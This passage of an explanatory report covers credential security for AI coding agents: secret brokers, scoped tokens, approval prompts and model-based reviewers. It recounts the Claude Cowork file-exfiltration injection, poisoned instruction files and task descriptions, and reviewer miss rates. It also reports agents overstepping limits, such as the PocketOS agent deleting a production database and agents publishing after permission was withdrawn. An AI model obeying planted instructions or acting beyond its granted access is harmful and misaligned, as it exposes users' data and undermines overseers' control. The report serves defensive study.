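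When a proxy masks a developer's personal token and swaps it in for the agent, GitHub still records the agent's actions as the developer's. Giving the agent its own identity keeps their actions separate, at least within Agyn's own platform. Benkovich and Valkov, who make the product, don't report a security test of it.

In a third design, the agent calls a vault. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes Corvic Security Vault, which stores each outside service as a "connector". The agent's code receives a list of connector names but no secrets. The code picks a connector, and the vault adds the login to requests for that connector's address.

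On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments on the vault from inside its sandbox. All five authors work for Corvic, so they were assessing their own system. Each experiment had access to one connector, and the authors decided before each check what result would count as a pass. All 16 checks passed:

- The code asked GitHub for details of the current user and got them, although it held no credential. Without a success like this, the other results might only have meant that the sandbox had no internet connection.
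- The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none of them looked like a key. None of 12 common credential files existed either.
- Three public websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no sign of the connector's login.
- OpenAI's API rejected a request because it had no credential, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub token there.
- Cloud servers can usually fetch temporary credentials of their own from a special address. Requests to two such addresses timed out.

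One connector, for the economic statistics database FRED, didn't work because the vault put the key in a header and FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the security checks.

The evaluation is useful for checking that the vault does what Corvic intends, but its sixteen checks can't show how well the vault would resist an attacker. The authors didn't test redirects, a compromised destination or automatic login renewal. They also didn't expose an agent to prompt injections while it used the vault, a test they consider the most valuable next step.

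They rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The scores are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Someone finds a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
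| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages leak | 16 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has the wrong settings | 9 | 6 |
| A connector has too much access | 20 | 15 |

The vault protects well against threats that involve exposing a secret. It does little about a connector with too much access, because an agent can still delete data through the vault if the token allows it.

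### Stealing a secret and misusing a permission

Yu and colleagues call the two problems extraction and misuse. In extraction, an attacker obtains the secret, or something derived from it that the service will accept. In misuse, the attacker gets the service to perform an operation that the user didn't authorise. A broker prevents extraction from the agent. It prevents misuse only if it also checks what each request does, and even then its protection is only as good as its rules.

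Suppose PocketOS had masked its Railway token with a broker like Claude Code's and named Railway's API as the permitted host. The agent would have found a placeholder in the file instead of the token, but it could still have sent the same request with the placeholder. The proxy would have swapped in the real token and forwarded the request, which would have deleted the database just as quickly.

Preventing extraction is still very useful. METR's attacker got an API key by asking an agent for it, then used the key elsewhere for three weeks. If a broker had held the key, the agent would have had no usable key to hand over. The attacker could still have sent requests through the researcher's computer, but only while that computer was running and connected to the broker. The broker could also have limited how many requests it accepted.

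SSH has long let programs use a key without holding it. A helper program, called an SSH agent, keeps the private key and signs login requests for other programs. Docker lets its sandboxes use the helper on the user's machine, so a coding agent can log in to a server but can't copy the key. Jin and colleagues rejected this design because a hijacked coding agent could still request signatures and use them to log in to other servers. Their broker therefore runs the command itself. Docker relies on its network rules to limit which servers the sandbox can contact.

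Yu and colleagues argue that a system must meet three requirements to rule out misuse. Every operation has to trace back to the user's approval, the approval has to cover that specific operation, and the operation can't exceed the limits the user set, such as an expiry time or a number of uses. They compared four secret managers and credential proxies, including the proxy pattern that Anthropic recommends to developers, and none fully met any of the three requirements. They based the ratings on public documentation and were proposing their own alternative.

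In one system, the agent proposes an operation and the user's device displays it. The user approves it with a passkey (a login key stored on a phone or computer), which produces a signature valid only for that operation. A separate program checks the signature, uses the credential once and returns the result. In a test, the system added 0.76 milliseconds per request, excluding the time a person takes to read and approve it.

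The system also accepts standing approvals that cover many operations, so nobody has to approve every request an agent makes. Standing approvals bring back some of the risk, because a hijacked agent could do anything they cover.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that gives each agent a short-lived token that works only for that agent and permits only certain actions. In the paper's own test, the broker blocked four kinds of attack that the default setup allowed, including token theft and a confused deputy. It has a similar limit, because a hijacked agent could still do whatever its token permitted. The potential harm depends on how narrow those permissions are.

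### When the attacker brings a key

In January 2026, security researchers found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, without stealing a credential. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, with access to a folder the user chooses. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and a proxy blocks connections to unapproved domains.

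One of the approved domains was `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work. The attacker hid instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account in a file that ended up in the user's folder. Claude read the file, followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder using the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved. The attacker could then download the files from their own account.

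PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* disclosed the attack two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, and described the underlying flaw as known but unresolved. Willison (2026) called the attack a "creative workaround". Hiding the user's credentials couldn't have prevented it, because the attack didn't use them.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. This proxy passes on only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic says the check had to happen on the user's side because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program.

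Anthropic had thought of its approved domains as places Claude could connect to. It now thinks of approving a domain as granting every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account. The same reasoning applies to other sites where anyone can open an account. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that allowing `github.com` could let data out.

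Masking might not stop a similar attack on Claude Code. The masking proxy replaces placeholders but doesn't filter content, so a request with an attacker's GitHub token and no placeholder would presumably go through. Docker's method might block the attack as a side effect, because if its proxy overwrote the attacker's token with the user's, the request would run under the user's account instead of the attacker's.

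### Practical gaps

A broker can add a credential only to traffic that passes through it. Claude Code sets environment variables that direct programs to its proxy, and many common tools follow them. Plain SSH and most database drivers (the libraries programs use to connect to databases) don't, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running these tools outside the sandbox, where masking doesn't apply.

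Masking is therefore not much help with most database passwords, a common kind of secret in the settings files that Apiiro searched. For databases and similar services, a developer can instead write a tool that runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated requests. This is one of two approaches in Anthropic's guide to deploying agents, and it also avoids decrypting traffic. However, the developer has to build and maintain the tool and decide which requests it will accept.

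Companies can also force all of a machine's traffic through a proxy, including traffic from programs that aren't configured to use one. They still have to get every program to trust the proxy's certificate, and some tools have trouble with proxies even then. For example, Bun, a popular JavaScript toolkit, has known problems downloading packages through the proxy in Claude Code on the web.

Masking also depends on the operating system. When a user masks a credential file on Linux, commands read a copy with a placeholder in it. On a Mac, they can't read the file at all, so any tool that logs in with it stops working. Anthropic's example of file masking uses the saved login for `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which would lose access to that login on a Mac. On Windows, masking works only inside Microsoft's Linux layer, like the rest of the sandbox.

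Some mistakes expose the secret without causing an error. A user can mask only the secret in a file by giving a search pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux skips the rule by default, which leaves the real file readable. Anthropic recommends blocking the whole file if the pattern might not match. Like the sandbox's other rules, masking doesn't affect the agent's file-reading tool.

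Docker's sandboxes have exceptions too. If a user signs in to some third-party agents from inside the sandbox, the real token ends up there. On Linux servers without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in a file that any process with the right permissions can read.

A broker is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, every agent that depends on it loses access at once. Because it holds every secret and may see decrypted traffic, someone who takes it over can get much more than they could from one agent. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a "high-value target" and mention a recent supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, one of four existing programs that Anthropic's guide suggests for building a proxy. Special hardware can protect secrets while the broker uses them, but neither CapSeal nor the system by Yu and colleagues includes it as standard.

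Anthropic's experience suggests that companies should be wary of writing their own broker. In the Cowork leak, the virtual machine worked as intended, but the proxy Anthropic had built failed. Even so, a company can probably guard one broker more easily than secrets left on its developers' machines and build servers.

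## Can access be narrowed to the task without blocking the work?

A broker keeps a credential away from an agent, but a hijacked or mistaken agent can still do whatever the credential permits, so limiting the harm means permitting less. Companies can already narrow a credential's scope, shorten its lifetime, and issue it to the agent instead of the user. Deciding what to permit before anyone knows how the agent will do the job is harder.

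### Tools for narrowing a credential

GitHub can do all three if a company runs its agent through a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own name. When a task starts, the company's server asks GitHub for an installation token and lists the repositories and permissions the task needs. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the token expires after one hour. To end access sooner, the company has to cancel the token or put a proxy in front of it.

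AWS also lets administrators narrow an agent's access for each task. An administrator gives the agent a role that covers its usual work, then attaches a session policy each time the agent starts a task. The session can use only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a permission boundary, which limits the role's permissions even if someone loosens the role's own policy.

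A company can also limit which resources a credential works on. For example, it can label its staging resources as open to agents and restrict the agent's credential to resources with that label. An agent that made the same mistake as the one at PocketOS could then delete a staging volume but not a production one.

An agent identity lets a service limit and log the agent's actions separately from its user's, but the service may still need to know which user the agent is working for. An OAuth extension called token exchange supports this. The agent's software presents the user's token and its own to a login server and receives a new one, which can have a narrower scope and name both the user and the agent. The service can then check both sets of permissions. AWS also recommends passing the user's identity along, because an agent's gateway may be able to reach data that the user isn't allowed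 to see.

Delegating authority gets harder when one agent hands part of a job to another. Surapani and colleagues argue that in a well-designed system, authority shrinks with each handoff. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a formal argument that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. It also describes a proposal to add agent credentials to OAuth, so that companies could adopt them without replacing their login systems.

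### One build fix from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build in a private repository called `shop` and open a pull request. The agent works in a sandbox, and the company's server gets tokens for it through a GitHub App.

| Step | Permission, for `shop` only | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Read the build log and the code | Read build runs and code | After one hour |
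| Edit the code and run the tests | None, because the agent works on its own copy | Not applicable |
| Push the fix to a new branch and open a pull request | Write code and pull requests | When the server cancels the token after the pull request opens, or after one hour |

GitHub blocks an agent using these tokens from reading the company's other private repositories or changing the settings of `shop`. It also blocks edits to the workflow files that define the automated builds, because those edits need a separate permission.

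On GitHub, permission to write code covers every branch and also allows merging pull requests, so the owner has to protect the main branch with a rule that requires somebody else's review.

This plan works if the fault is in the code of `shop`. But the build might have failed because a private library changed, in which case the agent has to read another repository. Or the workflow file might be wrong, and permission to change it is much more powerful, because workflows can often use a repository's secrets. The developer can't tell which permissions the fix needs when asking for it, because the agent finds that out later from the log.

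### Deciding before the task starts

The simplest approach is to sort agents into fixed tiers. GitHub's roles for people run from Read to Admin, and a company could give Read to agents that review code and Write to agents that fix it. Tiers are easy to understand and enforce but coarse. Noyan compared limits set for a whole department with limits set for each task, weighting each permission by its risk. Compared with granting every permission, department limits removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding task limits raised that to 84.4%.

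Developers may rarely set even coarse limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files for GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha calls this finding only indicative because the search software was fragile and found just 31 genuine cases. Madatha's system checks an agent's tier before the model runs. In tests, it blocked the violations Madatha planted, but the tests didn't measure its effect on developers' work.

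Another approach is to derive permissions from the task description, as Noyan's small language model does. The 84.4% figure overstates how well this approach works because it counts every permission removed, including necessary ones. The model withheld necessary permissions in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, did so in only 11% but granted unnecessary permissions in 42%.

Before running the tests, Noyan set a standard for practical use, which included a requirement that models withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met the full standard at any setting. Noyan compared the models' choices with a list of correct answers and didn't have agents carry out the tasks, so the results don't show how many tasks would have failed.

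The same problem appears in coding. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, which has 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model sees the task and the environment, then decides which files the agent may read, change or run. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions the work needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making the models generally more cautious wouldn't fix this, because they would probably leave out even more of the permissions the work needs.

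Sharma and colleagues propose authorising only the individual operations that a request implies. This works better for a payment than for a build fix, because nobody knows which operations a build fix needs until the agent has read the log.

### Finding out by taking permissions away

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests by experiment whether a task needs a permission. It studies the instruction files that many repositories keep to tell coding agents how to build and test the project. An attacker who can edit such a file can add an unrelated request.

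In their example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia tests the file as follows:

1. A language model translates the upload instruction into three permissions: reading the archive, running the upload program and connecting to the server.
2. An agent renames the function in a sandbox that allows all three, and ordinary software tests check the result.
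3. The agent starts again from the original project, with the same instructions, in a sandbox that lacks one of the permissions. Aletheia repeats this for each permission, so three permissions take four runs in total.
4. If the tests pass both with and without a permission, the renaming didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Aletheia also checks that each removal changes what the agent can access. Removing permission to read one file proves nothing if the agent is still allowed to read the whole folder.

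Aletheia flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and only 3 of 85 harmless ones. The process took about 44 seconds and cost $0.22 per file. Shi and colleagues measured detection, but not how much ordinary work would fail if a company enforced the reduced permissions. They also used only one model and one task, the renaming. A renaming needs so little access that almost any extra request looks unnecessary. Some of those requests would be legitimate in another task, such as an instruction to publish a package when an agent is preparing a release.

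The method also doesn't produce a complete list of what a task needs. An agent with two editing tools can still do the task if it loses one, but not if it loses both. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent might have failed for another reason.

Repeated runs make most sense for jobs that a company often gives its agents. AWS's Access Analyzer takes less work. It drafts a policy from the logs of what a role has done. But the logs record what an agent used, which could be more than it needed.

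### Letting access grow and shrink

Just-in-time access avoids much of the guessing about which permissions a task will need, because a system grants each permission when the task calls for it and withdraws it afterwards. The elastic least privilege proposal by Parkinson and colleagues is a detailed version of this. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can gain more, within an outer limit set by its owner. Each addition expires and uses up part of a budget. A ceiling rules out some combinations of permissions, however much budget is left.

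The cost per minute depends on what the agent borrows and what it has already handled. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. A multiplier then rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

The main forbidden combination is text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. The system multiplies the price of a request by 1.5 when one of the three is present and by 3 when two are. It refuses any request that would complete the combination. Repeated requests also raise the price.

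Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent fixing a build in a public repository. The agent has already been exposed to strangers' text in the public issues, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. After reading for six minutes, it finds the fault and asks for write access. Writing to a public repository can send information out, so the multiplier becomes 3 and the total rises to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later the agent pushes the fix and gives up both permissions, having used 93 units from a budget of 600. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

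In a second scenario, a malicious issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository a minute. When it asks to open a public pull request, the ceiling blocks it because the session already contains strangers' text and private data. After eight repositories, the agent doesn't have enough of its allowance left to borrow access to a ninth. The owner then gets a single request covering 22 private repositories, although the task was to summarize some issues.

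These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, not from a test with real agents. The budget limits how long an agent holds access, but copying a secret takes only seconds. The ceiling can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository. The limits apply only if all of the agent's access goes through the system, so an agent could bypass them by using an old administrator key stored in a file on the laptop where it runs.

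*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later tested part of the proposal by giving eight models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had far more power than necessary. The experimenters made the ordinary tools fail the first time with a temporary error, to see whether the model would switch to a more powerful one.

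Labels stating each tool's power reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels with irrelevant information didn't help. On most models, though, the power labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until each ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to use the least power worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half the tasks still weren't completed that way, and Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels should supplement enforced limits, not replace them.

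Training can have a larger effect. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalised it for using more access than each task needed. The share of new tasks it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. That result came from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached about 86% on a smaller set of tasks. They too say that trained restraint doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

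### Checking again as the action takes effect

A permission can stop being appropriate before the agent uses it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, since fixed, from Cursor, Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw. In five, something changed after a user gave approval. For example, a user approved running a script, and the script's contents changed before it ran. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the agent did.

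Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as the change. The permission must still be valid, it must name that exact action, and the facts it relied on must still be true.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone approves the change again but then withdraws that second approval. A check that tested each condition separately would let the change through, because the first approval is still in force and the second was for the current version. The proposed check blocks the change because no approval for version 8 is still in force.

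Santos-Grueiro tested this on two old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library. The agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production. In some runs, the test system withdrew permission to publish just after the agent had read it. Without the new check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published all 12 fixes in these runs. The code passed its tests, so a benchmark that evaluated only the code would have counted them as successes.

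With the check in place, none of the 12 fixes that had lost permission reached production. In 11 cases, the agent published to staging instead, which it had separate permission to do, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to find that option themselves. All 12 fixes that still had permission went through. Two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs barely tested the check.

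Santos-Grueiro's software for the check took less than a millisecond longer on average than a more direct program enforcing the same policy, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. This doesn't show how much delay a check adds, because both programs perform one. Refusals can leave work unfinished. In a separate set of tasks on other services, each model had 42 cases in which the agent could have regained permission legitimately and finished. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30, and the weakest model in 9. The rules can also be too strict. When a permission depended on the whole ticket staying unchanged, an edit to an irrelevant field caused a refusal.

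### What restriction costs

Readers can learn little about a defence from the number of attacks it stops unless its designers also report how much legitimate work it blocks. *Ajar* (2026) therefore scores defences on both the excess access they leave open and the necessary actions they refuse. A defence that refuses everything gets a perfect score for excess access and the worst possible score for necessary actions.

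*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's commands against a policy and runs them in a sandbox. The system let through 9 of 117 attempts to get round the rules and blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks. It blocked those 6 because the policy's settings allowed writing to a temporary folder but the sandbox's didn't. Claude Opus 5, relying on its own judgement, blocked only 1 of 30 harmless tasks but let through 53 of 59 attempts to get round the rules. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

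Davidovich and colleagues made the largest measurement of lost work, running 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction. The strictest level limited internet access to an approved list, made most of the disk read-only and removed root access (full administrative control of the machine). Under it, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most. Grok 4.5's fell the least, but its costs rose by far the most.

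Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy banned. The other 82 were still possible, although 32 needed a different solution from the benchmark's. A few of the tests rejected valid solutions under the restrictions, so the real losses were slightly smaller than these figures.

Davidovich and colleagues publish results at each level for two of the agents:

| Agent | No restrictions | No root access | All restrictions |
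|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% success, $13 | 56.6%, $14 | 53.9%, $15 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% success, $46 | 73.0%, $82 | 74.9%, $123 |

Removing root access caused most of the drop in success, and the other limits made little further difference. But root access on a temporary machine isn't a credential for anything outside that machine, so a company could let an agent install any software in a temporary container and still give it a token for only one repository.

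The experiment therefore doesn't show how much agents' work would suffer with narrower tokens. It also probably overstates the harm from well-designed restrictions, because nobody told the agents about the limits and they found out only when something failed. Santos-Grueiro's agents did well after a refusal when the instructions named an alternative, and a company can easily tell its agents what they may do and how to ask for more access.

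### Broad tokens, impatient users and poisoned requests

Access is harder to narrow when a service offers only an all-purpose token, as many do. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Some of those tokens may be narrow, like GitHub's fine-grained ones. If a service doesn't offer narrow tokens, a company can put a broker in front of the token to check each request. The company can also open a separate account that contains only what the agent needs, so that even a token with full access to the account reaches nothing else.

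People may also get tired of denied requests and give the agent broad credentials. AWS warns against giving an agent sweeping permissions for convenience, and against adding permissions after every error without asking whether the agent should have them. People often leave access too broad even when no agent is involved. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

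To reduce the number of requests, the system suggests that the owner add a permission to the baseline if the agent keeps borrowing it, and remove permissions that go unused. Nobody has tested whether this would keep users patient. It should help with routine work like the build fix, where the same few permissions come up every time, but less with unusual jobs.

More seriously, an attacker can influence the task description. Noyan warns that a model that chooses permissions will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description." Coding agents are especially exposed because the description is often a bug report from a stranger. One precaution is to set permissions from the user's own request before the agent reads anything else, but that wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the employee pasted in the attacker's prompt.

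The system therefore needs some limits that don't depend on the text of the task. Noyan tried banning certain combinations of permissions and tested what would happen if an attacker got past the model completely. In three departments, the bans removed only 11.5% to 13.6% of risk-weighted access and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. A fixed limit on which resources the agent can reach is cruder but more dependable. In the build-fix example, whoever installs the GitHub App chooses the repositories it covers, and GitHub won't issue the app a token for any other private repository, regardless of the task description.

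## Can approvals, automatic reviewers and logs make up for broad access?

Narrowing access takes effort and sometimes blocks legitimate work, so a company might prefer to leave an agent's access broad and supervise its actions. A person can approve actions before they run, a second model can review them, or a security team can read the logs afterwards. All three methods depend on a person or model recognising a bad action in time to limit the damage.

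### Asking a person first

Anthropic originally had Claude Code ask its user before editing files, running most commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to them.

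A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Most requests are harmless, such as running a test, and someone who read every one carefully might still approve 97 in 100. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no. But users can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and they rarely have a similar reason to refuse a test run.

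An experiment that Anthropic reported in August is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

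The testers' own data wasn't at stake, so developers probably do better at work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But a third said they had become less careful over time, which fits the drop during Anthropic's sessions.

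Developers who are careful with code aren't necessarily careful with permissions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, which isn't a significant difference. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who hadn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

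Even a careful reader sometimes can't make a good decision, because the request shows a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script. The Prisma command that wiped a website's database had the same problem.

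*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with each request. In the simulation, a system that asks for approval of everything can be less safe than one that asks less often. The paper didn't study real people, but the testers' falling refusal rate suggests that the assumption about tiredness is realistic.

A sandbox reduces permission requests without requiring anyone to approve actions blindly. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, permission requests in internal use fell by 84%. Most of the remaining requests were to go beyond the sandbox, and those are the ones most worth reading. Anthropic didn't report whether its staff read them more carefully, but the result suggests that limits on access make human approval more practical, which is a reason to use the two together.

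### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

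Resilient Cyber describes this as a deliberate change of strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives it less weight, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often." The interruption rates can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. A person who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every problem or very few.

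Interrupting works best when an agent goes wrong gradually. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. A developer has several minutes to notice that an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Anthropic also warns that problems become harder to spot as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

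### A second model as reviewer

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. A model therefore now reviews many of the actions that users were previously asked to approve.

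The reviewer reads the user's messages and the action the agent wants to take. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It makes a quick first check and, if that raises a concern, reasons through the case before deciding. File reads and ordinary project edits skip the review. Anthropic says it exempts the edits because developers can review them through version control.

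When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In one of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block, an agent hit a login error and started searching settings and files for another token. The PocketOS incident began in much the same way. In another example, an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing information but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and stopped it.

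In March, Anthropic published results from three sets of test cases:

| Test cases | Number | What counts as an error | Quick check alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went further than the user wanted | 52 | Allowing a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowing a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

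The slower check makes auto mode much less annoying but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 17% of the actions in which the agent overreached, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

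Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an automatic reviewer had allowed. In most cases, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request may not mean to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Auto mode looked much better than people in the August experiment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers, including 800 that a tester approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode, and may do so to suit the task, and because a model graded the harm.

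Outside testing led to some improvement in the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some attacks, so the improvement couldn't have come simply from fixing the ones Anthropic had seen.

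Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer, a reduction of about two thirds.

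Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in them but is fairly frank about the limits. It says auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

A reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions reduces their number by a factor of about six. What each remaining action can do still depends on the agent's credentials.

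### When nobody has stated the limits

Automatic reviewers do far worse when a request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster where some jobs belonged to other people. Its auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions. The researchers stress that this rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

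In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to test the reviewers in three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-bounds actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. Replacing the reviewers with stronger models didn't reliably help.

The reviewers usually hadn't been given the rule that the agent broke. In 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files and mean only their own, without saying so. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and where, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate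 actions.

The added sentence changed the agents' behaviour even more. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted anything out of bounds in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct, unlike those a busy developer would write.

This weakens the case for using a reviewer instead of narrow access. A reviewer works well on these tasks only if someone has said what the agent may touch, and anyone who can say that has already done much of the work of choosing a narrower credential. A narrower credential also avoids the 8% miss rate, as long as the service enforces it properly. Reviewers are still useful for limits a service can't express, such as a rule that an agent may delete only files from finished projects.

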